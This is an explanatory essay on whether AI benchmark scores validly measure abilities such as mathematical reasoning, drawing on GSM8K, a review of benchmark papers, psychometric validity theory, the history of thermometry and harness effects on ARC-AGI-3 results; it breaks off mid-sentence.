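# When benchmark scores stand in for abilities: the validity of AI evaluation proxies

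## What a benchmark is and what its score is taken to show

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a surface from which surveyors measured heights. AI developers publish benchmark scores when they release a system, and lawmakers now rely on them too. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risks.

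Most people who read a benchmark score want to know whether the system can reason, write working software or refuse dangerous requests, rather than how it did on the particular test items. They use the score as a proxy, something measured in place of what they want to know. How good a proxy it is depends on the link between the test and the ability, and readers can't judge that link from a high score alone.

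### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes a benchmark as having four parts: a problem to solve (the task), a standard dataset, a metric and a public leaderboard. GSM8K, a widely used collection of school mathematics problems, is simple enough to illustrate each part.

The task is to solve a short word problem whose answer is a number. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reprints one in which a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver has to find the total, 72. According to OpenAI, which made the benchmark, each problem takes two to eight steps and needs little beyond addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

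*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the dataset, which holds about 8,500 such problems. Contract workers wrote the problems and other workers solved them, and a problem entered the set only if the two answers matched. About 7,500 problems are used for training, and about 1,000 are set aside for the test.

The metric is exact match. A system gets an item right if its final number equals the stored answer, and its score is the share of test items it gets right. Only the final number is graded, so sound reasoning with a slip in the last line earns nothing, and a correct number reached by faulty reasoning earns full credit. The leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their scores.

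### From narrow problems back to general claims

Benchmarks of this kind grew out of disappointment with ambitious promises about AI. Freiesleben and Zezulka recall that in 1966 the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a substantial part of an artificial visual system. That project and others like it fell far short of their goals. Funding fell, and officials at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency and a main funder of the field, had no good way to tell whether anyone was making progress.

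In the late 1980s DARPA adopted what researchers now call the Common Task Framework. The organisers choose one narrow problem, such as transcribing speech, and give every team the same training data. They then score each team's program on data the team has not seen. According to an abstract for a talk at a 2011 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the practice dates to 1987 and was first meant to protect against fraud. It also turned out that teams could easily learn from one another, because they worked on the same problem and measured results the same way. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the method's spread through speech recognition and machine translation to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA.

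Benchmarking worked because the claims based on scores were narrow. In MNIST, a typical benchmark, the program sees a small grey image of a handwritten digit and names the digit. Current methods get about 99.87% right, and you don't need a theory of reading to understand that figure. Benchmarks later drove progress in sorting photographs (ImageNet) and in predicting the shapes of proteins, where success in a long-running benchmark contest led to a Nobel Prize in 2024.

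Claims about general abilities returned with language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. A language model will attempt an answer to almost any question, so people ask how well it reasons, or how safe it is, without specifying a task. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues describe a shift within a decade from clean, well-defined targets such as digit recognition to abstract and often vague ones such as "reasoning" and "harmlessness". GSM8K falls between the two. Its items are narrow grade-school math word problems, but Cobbe and colleagues built it to diagnose failures in "multi-step mathematical reasoning", a much broader ability.

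### Three statements about one score

Suppose a language model answers 900 of 1,000 GSM8K test items correctly. People tend to make three different claims about the model, often together: that it scored 90% on these items, that it would score about 90% on more items like these, and that it can do mathematics.

The statement "It scored 90% on these items" reports an event, and only a faulty answer key or a scoring mistake could make it false. Even when the statement is true, the score may not be fully reliable. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result, whether or not that result is correct. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model that answers 900 of 1,000 items correctly on one run may answer 893 or 906 correctly on the next.

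Statistics can support the prediction that a model "would score about 90% on more items like these." Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together suffice. The test items must be independent of the model, which contamination (the presence of test items or their answers in the training data) would violate. The items must also be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. With 1,000 items and a score of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000), or just under one percentage point, so the long-run score probably lies between 88% and 92%. But the prediction covers only further word problems written by the same kind of workers under the same instructions, and not, for example, problems from another country's textbooks.

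"It can do mathematics" is a different kind of claim, and testing the system on more items of the same kind would not establish it. Mathematical ability is a construct, an attribute that people infer from test results because they cannot observe it directly. The claim also attributes a capability, which is what a system can do across a range of situations rather than what it did on one test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

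A benchmark score can overstate or understate a model's ability. A model that has memorised the answers scores well without having the ability being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a low score does not necessarily mean the ability is missing, because results also depend on the wording of the prompt, the required answer format and limits on length. For example, a model may assign the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones but fail to reply in the required format.

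Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, since personality can't be observed directly either. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure, and psychologists gather several kinds of evidence for it. Content validity is the degree to which the items cover the important parts of the construct. GSM8K has high content validity as a test of primary-school arithmetic but low content validity as a test of mathematics, since it contains no proofs and hardly any geometry. Convergent validity is agreement between different tests of the same construct. Models that rank high on GSM8K, for example, should also rank high on other mathematics tests. Discriminant validity is lower agreement between tests of different constructs than between tests of the same one. If GSM8K scores tracked reading scores as closely as they tracked other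 mathematics scores, that would suggest GSM8K largely measures reading.

Criterion validity is how well scores predict an outcome that matters outside the test, such as how often a model gives a pupil correct help with homework. Face validity means only that a test looks right at first sight.

A benchmark can yield the same score every time while its items miss part of the construct, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, so high reliability does not make up for a lack of validity. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) warns that a test with high construct validity for humans may lose that validity when the subject is a machine. For example, a twelve-year-old who solves GSM8K problems can very probably also count change and notice when a question makes no sense. Teachers know this from long experience with children, but nobody has comparable experience with a new model.

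Stating the construct before building the test is therefore important. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) distinguish the loose background idea (such as "mathematical reasoning"), an explicit definition of it, the instrument (items and metric) and the resulting measurements. They argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the loose idea to the instrument.

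### What 445 benchmark papers contain

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how far the makers of language-model benchmarks attend to these issues. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model then screened the titles and abstracts, leaving 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. In a hand-checked sample of 50 articles, the automatic screen had caught eight of the nine relevant ones. A reviewer then coded each article using a shared set of questions about the benchmark's target, tasks and metric, and the authors' claims.

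Reasoning was the most common target, at 18.5% of articles. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions contested, meaning that the term has many rival definitions or no clear one. In an article for general readers, Bean and colleagues wrote that about half of papers lack a clear definition, which is true only if contested definitions count as unclear.

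Benchmark authors often chose items that were easy to obtain. In 12.3% of cases they took all their items from readily accessible datasets, which is called convenience sampling, and the results section reports that another 27.0% did so for some items. (The recommendations in the same paper give 27.0% as the share that used convenience sampling at all, so the total is either 27% or 39%.) Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined range of possible tasks. Convenience sampling can distort a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, examiners who write a no-calculator exam choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses the exam cannot show how well a model handles awkward numbers.

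Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared results. *EvalSafetyGap* rightly cautions that this does not mean that every reported difference is noise. However, readers cannot tell which differences are noise. For example, on a test of 1,000 items, two models' scores of 91% and 90% differ by less than the standard error of the difference, which is about 1.3 points if the two results are treated as independent.

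Of the articles, 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measures what it was meant to measure. Results were compared with those on similar benchmarks in 35.2%, and 32.4% gave a human baseline. The paper also counts 31.2% as making a comparison with a more realistic setting, but the tallies in its appendix suggest that most of these made no such comparison. The reviewers counted 119 benchmarks because they considered them realistic in themselves, and only 23 came with an actual comparison, so evidence of criterion validity was very rare.

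However, when reviewers were asked whether an article's claims stayed within the scope of its own definition, they answered yes 435 times and no 18 times. Benchmark authors therefore seem to rarely overclaim outright, at least in peer-reviewed papers. Overly broad claims such as "it can do mathematics" more likely start with a loose definition, or with people who quote the score later.

The shares for definitions, sampling and validity evidence are best read as rough magnitudes, because reviewers often disagreed on how to code them. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles and agreed 68.1% of the time on average across 30 questions. They agreed in 92.7% of cases on whether claims matched definitions, but in only 53.7% on whether the article defined its target at all, a yes-or-no question on which two coin tosses would match half the time. Agreement was also low on whether a definition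 was contested (48.8%), whether the article assessed its benchmark's validity (53.7%) and how it sampled the items (37.8%). The 16.0% for statistics rests on a more concrete question, though the published agreement figures do not cover it.

From the review Bean and colleagues derived eight recommendations, and they tried them out on GSM8K.

| Recommendation | What benchmark makers should do | How GSM8K fares |
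|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State what the test covers and leaves out; measure sub-skills separately | Clear scope, but one score mixes reading comprehension with logical reasoning |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for other skills, such as following a format | Arithmetic slips can lower the score; the authors gave their own model a calculator but did not build one into the benchmark |
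| Construct a representative dataset | Sample items from the whole range of the task; include variations that trip up language models | Varied problems with human checks, but no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Report what older material the test contains and how results compare | Does not arise: the problems were new |
| Prepare for contamination | Check for leaks; keep some items secret | No secret items; models do markedly worse on new, similar questions |
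| Use statistical methods | Report sample size and uncertainty | Several runs, with standard deviations |
| Conduct an error analysis | Find out whether failures stem from the target skill or from something else | None |
| Justify construct validity | Argue for each step from definition to task to claim | Comparison with older mathematics sets, but no account of how word problems relate to reasoning in general |

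They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of answering grade-school math questions, that contamination has probably helped raise scores on it since 2021, and that readers need more guidance when those scores are interpreted as evidence of "logical reasoning" and not only of solving "math problems".

The GSM8K case also shows that a review of papers can record what authors wrote but cannot establish whether their tests are sound. A paper with no error analysis may describe a sound test, as the GSM8K paper apparently does, and a test may fail when checked against other tests even if its paper has a careful section on validity. Finding out requires running models on the benchmarks and studying the scores, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) does with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies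 release without peer review, some of which are very influential in public debate.

Even if a benchmark met all eight recommendations, the inference from its score to the ability would still need justification. The checklist requires benchmark makers to argue for the link between the items and the ability, but it doesn't specify what kind of argument would succeed, and philosophers, psychometricians and machine-learning researchers disagree about this. For example, if a model answered 900 of these 1,000 word problems correctly, they disagree about what else must be true before anyone may conclude that it can do mathematics.

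## The view that a score measures a real property of the system

A realist about AI abilities holds that the model that answered 900 of the 1,000 word problems must really have mathematical ability, much as a cup of tea really has a temperature. The realist also holds that this ability must help explain why the model got 900 right while another got 600. Anyone who says that a model scored well "because it is good at maths" takes this view, knowingly or not.

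The best-known statement of this view comes from psychology. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a test validly measures an attribute when the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. They contrast this with the validity theory of their time, which focused on what scores mean and how they correlate. They want psychologists to ask whether attributes exist and how they cause test results.

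A score can correlate with a property without measuring it. Newer language models tend to get higher GSM8K scores, so the scores correlate with release dates, but nobody thinks GSM8K measures release dates. The causal definition excludes this case because a release date doesn't cause a model to answer correctly. A definition based on correlation needs a further rule to exclude this case and others like it.

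The causal view also gives a reason to expect a model to succeed on new problems. If one ability produced the 900 right answers, the model will still have that ability when the problems come from another country's textbooks. Right answers that came from leaked test items give no such reason. If differences in leakage caused the differences in scores, GSM8K would be an invalid measure of mathematical ability for these models, even if all of them had some.

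The definition is strict, and most scores, including those on GSM8K, have several causes. Borsboom's two conditions don't specify how much of the variation in scores must come from the intended attribute, or how to check a test against an attribute that nobody can observe.

### The precedent of the thermometer

Physicists once had the same difficulty with temperature and overcame it, which makes thermometry the realist's best precedent. The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Granados Mateo explains the book's argument in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, and NYU's course slides, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce its data.

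A liquid thermometer shows only how far a liquid has expanded. You need a rule to convert that expansion into a temperature, but you can't check the rule without already knowing the temperatures. Instrument makers could mark 0 where water freezes and 100 where it boils, but thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings between those marks. When a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26.

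Even the boiling point of water could serve as a standard only after investigators had specified the pressure, the vessel and the position of the thermometer. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, and the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled.

De Luc also tried to find out which liquid gave the right temperature. He mixed equal amounts of freezing and boiling water and assumed that the mixture's temperature was exactly halfway between the two, or 40 on his scale, where water boiled at 80. Mercury came closest at 38.6, against 33.7 for alcohol and 19.2 for water. However, the method works only if each extra degree takes the same amount of heat, which the chemist John Dalton denied. De Luc was therefore relying on a disputed theory of heat to test the instrument people needed to study heat.

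In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault settled for a more modest test, which was whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied something that shouldn't matter. Mercury thermometers failed when he varied the glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers did better, and two filled with air at different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees up to about 340°C. The test assumes little more than that a thing can't have two temperatures at once, so instruments that disagree can't all be right.

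Passing the test doesn't prove an instrument correct, because two types might each be consistent and still disagree with each other. Agreement between lines of work that had started separately eventually justified the air thermometer. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined an absolute temperature scale from the theory of heat engines and revised it in light of James Joule's work on energy. Thomson and Joule then showed by experiment that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with that scale, as an early paper, *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, records. Chang calls the general pattern epistemic iteration. Scientists start from standards they can't fully justify, then correct those standards using what they have learned with them.

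Thermometry shows that a measure can be sound even though nobody can compare it directly with the thing it measures. AI researchers could develop their tests in the same way. They could write several mathematics tests to the same specification, check that each model gets about the same score on all of them, and drop any test that gives different scores from the rest. They could use the remaining tests to develop a theory of how models solve problems, which would help them write better tests.

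Reasoning may not turn out to be like temperature. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* (2018), a conference abstract that applies Chang's ideas to medical questionnaires, argues that scientists can standardise the meaning of "temperature" but not that of "quality of life". Many targets of AI benchmarks seem closer to quality of life, because their definitions are often contested and repeated measurement can't settle a disagreement about what a word should cover.

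### A formula for ability

Psychometricians, who design and analyse tests, often express the realist view through item response theory. It treats ability as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a statistical model uses to explain observed scores. In a common version, the chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is one half. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises as ability passes the item's difficulty.

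Take an easy item with b = −1 and a = 1, and a hard item with b = 1 and a = 2. For a model with θ = 0, the exponent on the easy item is −1 × (0 + 1) = −1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the chance of a correct answer is 1/1.37, or 73%. On the hard item the exponent is −2 × (0 − 1) = 2, exp(2) is about 7.39, and the chance is 1/8.39, or 12%. The same sums for two abler models give:

| Ability θ | Easy item (b = −1, a = 1) | Hard item (b = 1, a = 2) |
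|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 12% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 2 | 95% | 88% |

Going from θ = 0 to θ = 1 adds 15 percentage points on the easy item and 38 on the hard one, so the hard item separates these models much better. Nobody knows any of the three numbers beforehand, so a program searches for the values that make the full record of right and wrong answers most probable. The result is more informative than a percentage because it takes account of which items a model got right. It can also expose bad items. If the strongest models keep failing a supposedly easy problem, the stored answer may be wrong.

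Even a very good fit doesn't prove that θ is the ability in the benchmark's name. Models could answer a mathematics benchmark without doing any mathematics, by recalling problems from their training data. They would recall problems that appear on many web pages more often than rare ones, and models with more storage would recall more of both. The formula could fit their answers very well, but b would reflect how rare a problem is and θ would reflect how much a model can store, which is a real property but not mathematical ability.

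A good fit also does not prove that θ is a single thing. Suppose GSM8K items require both reading and arithmetic, the two skills are unrelated inside the models, and developers improve both whenever they train a larger model. The skills would then rise together across models, so a single θ could account for the scores even though nothing inside any model corresponds to it. A realist can test for this by including models that break the pattern, such as one with extra training only in arithmetic. If a single θ no longer fits, it was a summary of two skills. Psychologists have long had a similar dispute about general intelligence.

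θ may also not be a quantity in the way that length is. If we replace θ with φ = exp(θ), and b with β = exp(b), the formula becomes φᵃ / (φᵃ + βᵃ), which gives the same chances for every model and every item. The three models in the table are evenly spaced on the old scale, at 0, 1 and 2, but on the new one they are at 1, 2.7 and 7.4. No set of answers could show which spacing is right. Michell (2004), a critic of psychological measurement, objects that claims to measure with such models rest entirely on their weakest part, an assumption about the form that random error takes. He thinks psychometricians have neglected to test whether psychological attributes are quantities at all. His objection is a strong one against statements such as "the new model improved twice as much as the last one". It is weaker against the claim that one model is more able than another, because both scales put the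 models in the same order.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that these models make consistent sense only if θ is real. Anyone who adopts the formula is therefore committed to θ being real, but the argument is not evidence that it is. The paper also limits what θ can explain. Data from many test-takers can support the claim that one outscored another because it had more of the ability, but they don't show how either one produces its answers. An analysis of fifty language models, for example, doesn't show how any one of them solves a word problem. Researchers who want to know that must include the individual process in their model.

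### What it is for a model to have an ability

A realist about an ability does not have to describe the mechanism behind it. Sugar in a dry jar is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. An ability may also be a disposition, a tendency to succeed in the right conditions that exists even when nobody is testing for it.

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply this idea to language models. On their account, a model has a capability if, in at least one set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". Trying in their sense requires no will or desire, and a model tries to add when adding is the best explanation of its output.

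They propose testing this by varying the input and checking that the answer changes when, and only when, something that matters to the task changes. A model that answers 57 when a user types "What is 23 + 34?" should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, but should still answer 57 when the user asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". If the user had first told the model to reply 57 to every question, it would answer 57 in every case, and its correct answer would be no evidence that it can add.

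To evaluate a model, researchers collect its answers to many items under several sets of conditions and discard those that fail the test for trying. They then check whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions. Suppose 200 of our model's 1,000 answers fail the test, of which 120 are correct (perhaps memorised) and 80 are wrong (perhaps replies that ignored the question). That leaves 780 correct answers out of 800, or 97.5%. With a different mix of discarded answers, the score could instead fall below the original 90%. Harding and Sharadin caution that the conclusion becomes less reliable as more answers are discarded.

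The account relies on an old distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, what someone is able to do, and performance, what they do on a given occasion. An antiques expert who fails to spot a forged vase in a badly lit room still has her expertise. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines, whose odd mistakes may reveal a deep difference from human minds or only a superficial one.

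Good performance can also mislead. Harding and Sharadin describe a 2019 study of BERT, an early language model that scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that reused enough words from the premises. When the researchers tested it on items where these rules gave wrong answers, its performance dropped.

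A model's defender could use the distinction to dismiss every failure as a matter of performance. Harding and Sharadin's definition partly prevents this, because it requires that the model reliably succeed under some conditions. Evaluators can therefore demonstrate an ability by finding such conditions, though failing to find them doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

### The model or the model with its harness

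Those conditions include the harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory during a test. Some researchers call it a scaffold. If the harness greatly affects the score, it is unclear whether the score measures a property of the model or of the model and harness together.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a system has to explore, work out the aim and plan its moves. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number that human players needed. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 3 September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

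ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condensed long conversations with a feature that OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through before it acts:

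| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort levels. When effort is held constant, the scores from the two harnesses differ by 36 points at "max", 45 at "high" and about 80 at "low". The effect of the effort setting also depends on the harness. Changing it moves the score by as much as 45 points with the Standard harness, but by about three with the Provider Adapter.

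OpenAI had already found a similar effect in its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness had deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI was testing its own model and recommending its own software, which is a reason for caution, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

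Many reports confused the harnesses and compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out after TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake.

By Harding and Sharadin's definition, Astra can play these games well, because playing them well under one set of conditions is enough. On this view, the Standard harness hides the ability, as an exam would if pupils had to hand in their rough work after every line. But the definition doesn't limit how much of the work a harness may do. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For one maze game, Astra built a route finder and a simulator of the moving guards. ARC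 Prize credits the PRO-LONG results to the model and its tools together, and notes that its human players had no such tools.

Harding and Sharadin treat what counts as part of the model largely as a matter of convention. For them, the model is the mathematical function at its core, but anything evaluators keep fixed in every test may also count as part of it, and a complicated enough harness makes a new model. This is sensible practice but awkward for a realist, because whether a property exists shouldn't depend on what evaluators have agreed to call the model.

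The realist's best answer is that combinations have real properties too. A car's top speed is real even though it depends on the tyres. I think this answer succeeds, but it narrows the claim. A score then belongs to a particular model in a particular harness, and people who use the same model with other software can't assume it applies to them. Regnault's test leads to a similar conclusion. Two harnesses that give one model 62.7% and 98.6% at the same setting are like two thermometers that disagree in the same water. But everyone knew that a thermometer's glass was part of the instrument, whereas a harness that preserves a model's reasoning could be part of the instrument or part of the thing being measured.

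Effects on other benchmarks are smaller. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects and grades solutions by running tests on the repaired code. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reported in a newsletter post that changing only the harness moved scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Both models date from 2025. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) has since advised against using the benchmark because of contamination, so the figures are better evidence about harnesses than about programming ability.

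The software matters much less on simple question-and-answer tests. In the same study, one model's average on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, ranged from 74% to 80% as the prompt and the degree of randomness varied. With so few questions, chance alone could explain the spread. So the objection about harnesses is most serious for tests in which a model takes many steps and has to remember what it has done.

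Epoch AI suggests using a standard harness to compare models and the best available product to find out what is possible. A standard harness may suit one developer's models better than another's, while tailoring the harness to each model could lead developers to tune it to the test. ARC Prize now publishes clearly labeled results from both kinds of harness, so readers can choose the figure closest to their own use.

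### The missing inner cause

Even if everyone agrees on the evaluation harness, Borsboom's definition still requires that something in the system cause the score. A disposition may not be enough, because saying that sugar dissolves because it is soluble, for example, explains very little until we know what chemical structure is responsible.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that nobody has found such a structure for the broad abilities of language models, and that the burden of proof is on the realist. In people, reasoning has a plausible connection with mechanisms in the brain, though psychologists dispute this. He thinks it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond producing behaviour that resembles human reasoning.

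A realist could identify the ability with the behaviour itself. Freiesleben replies that this gives up the claim that the ability causes the behaviour, because a model's success on one reasoning task doesn't cause its success on another. One could instead conclude that, without an inner cause, nobody should speak of measuring abilities in language models. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, since talk of abilities helps people describe and predict what models do.

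The realist can give a better reply by pointing to the history of the thermometer. In 1821 the physicist Pierre-Simon Laplace defended the air thermometer with a theory that heat is a material fluid called caloric. The air thermometer was a good instrument even though no such fluid exists. People can therefore measure a real quantity before they know what it consists of, and the fact that no one has identified a cause in language models doesn't show that there is none. But physicists had grounds for confidence in the meantime, because different instruments and methods converged on the same values. Without similar agreement among tests of reasoning, the realist can only hope that a cause will be found.

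Researchers can also look for the cause directly. In mechanistic interpretability, they study a model's internal computations and try to identify the parts that produce a given behaviour. When they alter such a part and the behaviour changes as predicted, they have the kind of causal evidence that Borsboom's account requires. Freiesleben acknowledges such successes, but the ones he cites are narrow and concern facts about places such as Paris, the representation of the Golden Gate Bridge, and operations such as addition.

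The notes that models write as they work are an intermediate kind of evidence. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact shorthand. This is roughly what a designer would hope to see if the games test the ability to model an unfamiliar world, and it makes luck or guesswork an unlikely explanation of the score. But notes are part of a model's output and may not reveal everything that produced its moves.

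For GSM8K, the work on addition gives the realist some support, because every model that solves these problems has to do arithmetic. But to solve the problem about the girl who sells clips, a model must also work out that "half as many" means dividing 48 by two, and that the question asks for the total of both months. To support "it can do mathematics" on Borsboom's terms, researchers would need to find the parts of the model that do this kind of work across many sorts of problem, then disable them and check that scores fell on several different mathematics tests while reading scores held steady. The mechanisms that Freiesleben lists fall far short of this standard.

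## The view that validity belongs to the inference drawn from a score

A school considering an AI mathematics tutor has to decide what it may conclude from a score of 90% before researchers have found the parts of a language model that do mathematics. Psychologists were in much the same position in the early 1950s, when they used tests of traits such as anxiety without expecting to identify those traits with anything in the body. From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked on what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), then explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* how to defend a test of something that nobody can observe.

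### A network of expected relations

One of their examples is a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together at a constant rate, and 0 means that they have no tendency to rise together.) A psychologist who uses the test only to predict sweating doesn't need to interpret the scores. But if she says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a colleague may reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat at the news too.

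She can answer him with further evidence. In the example, the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety score higher on average than patients with depression. If the test measured ambition, its scores should also correlate with social class and career aims, but they hardly do.

Cronbach and Meehl call the set of expected relations a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. Its laws, which may be strict or statistical, connect constructs with one another and with things people can observe. Saying what anxiety is means stating the laws in which it occurs. Two tests that look nothing alike can still measure the same thing if the network connects both to one construct. For example, physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of the gas in a room, although they measure the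 two differently.

A network for mathematical ability in language models might include the expectations that models with more of it do better at algebra and geometry and more often detect when a problem leaves out a necessary number. It might also include a weaker link between mathematical ability and reading ability. The 900 correct answers on GSM8K would then support the claim that a model can do mathematics to the extent that these expectations hold for the same models.

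People who accept different networks will interpret the same evidence differently. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the other that it doesn't. Similarly, two researchers could disagree about whether GSM8K measures mathematical ability if only one of them thinks writing proofs is central to mathematics.

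The paper also shows how to put rough bounds on a test's validity. Suppose psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetical knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at practical puzzles that call for some creativity, they share 36% of their variation. The share due to creativity seems to lie between 36% and 84%. The lower figure is tentative because the test and the puzzles might share something other than creativity.

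A failed expectation has three possible explanations. If models with high GSM8K scores turned out to be no better than others at noticing missing numbers, the benchmark might not measure mathematical ability, the network might connect the two skills incorrectly, or the experiment might have been flawed. Researchers may revise the network, but Cronbach and Meehl require them to test the revised version on fresh data, because otherwise they could change it to fit the results they already had.

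This is a lot of work, and Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers use such networks to measure construct validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are.

### From tests to interpretations and uses

Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the American testing organisation ETS, made this idea the centre of his theory. He held that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted or used, not of the test alone. On this view, a GSM8K score could support a claim about school arithmetic but not one about reasoning, and there would be no further fact about whether GSM8K itself is valid.

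Messick (1979), in *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*, distinguished two questions that people often confuse: the scientific question of whether a test adequately measures a characteristic, and the ethical question of whether anyone should use it for a given purpose. Psychologists answer the first with evidence, while the answer to the second depends on the likely social consequences. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, added that validity is a matter of degree and that new findings can raise or lower it. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1994), he also objected to treating content, criterion and construct validity as separate types that can substitute for one another.

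*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a book on machine learning by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, restates Messick's theory as six questions about a score. Hardt and Recht write that machine-learning practitioners are most familiar with the question of whether the score predicts outside criteria. They recommend asking the others too, such as whether the construct has a sound theory behind it and what risks come with using the score.

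Michael Kane, a theorist of educational measurement, turned this view into a procedure. As Freiesleben and Zezulka explain it, a person who wants to use a score first states the conclusion and the assumptions it depends on, then collects evidence on whether those assumptions hold. Kane compares the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge. If one span fails, the bridge can't be crossed, however solid the others are, so researchers should spend their effort on the weakest step.

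### Measurement plus assumptions

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Kane's procedure to machine learning in the paper that *Philosophy of Science* accepted in August 2026. They regard it as compatible with Borsboom's causal account, because his account concerns what exists and theirs concerns what people may conclude. Their schema is

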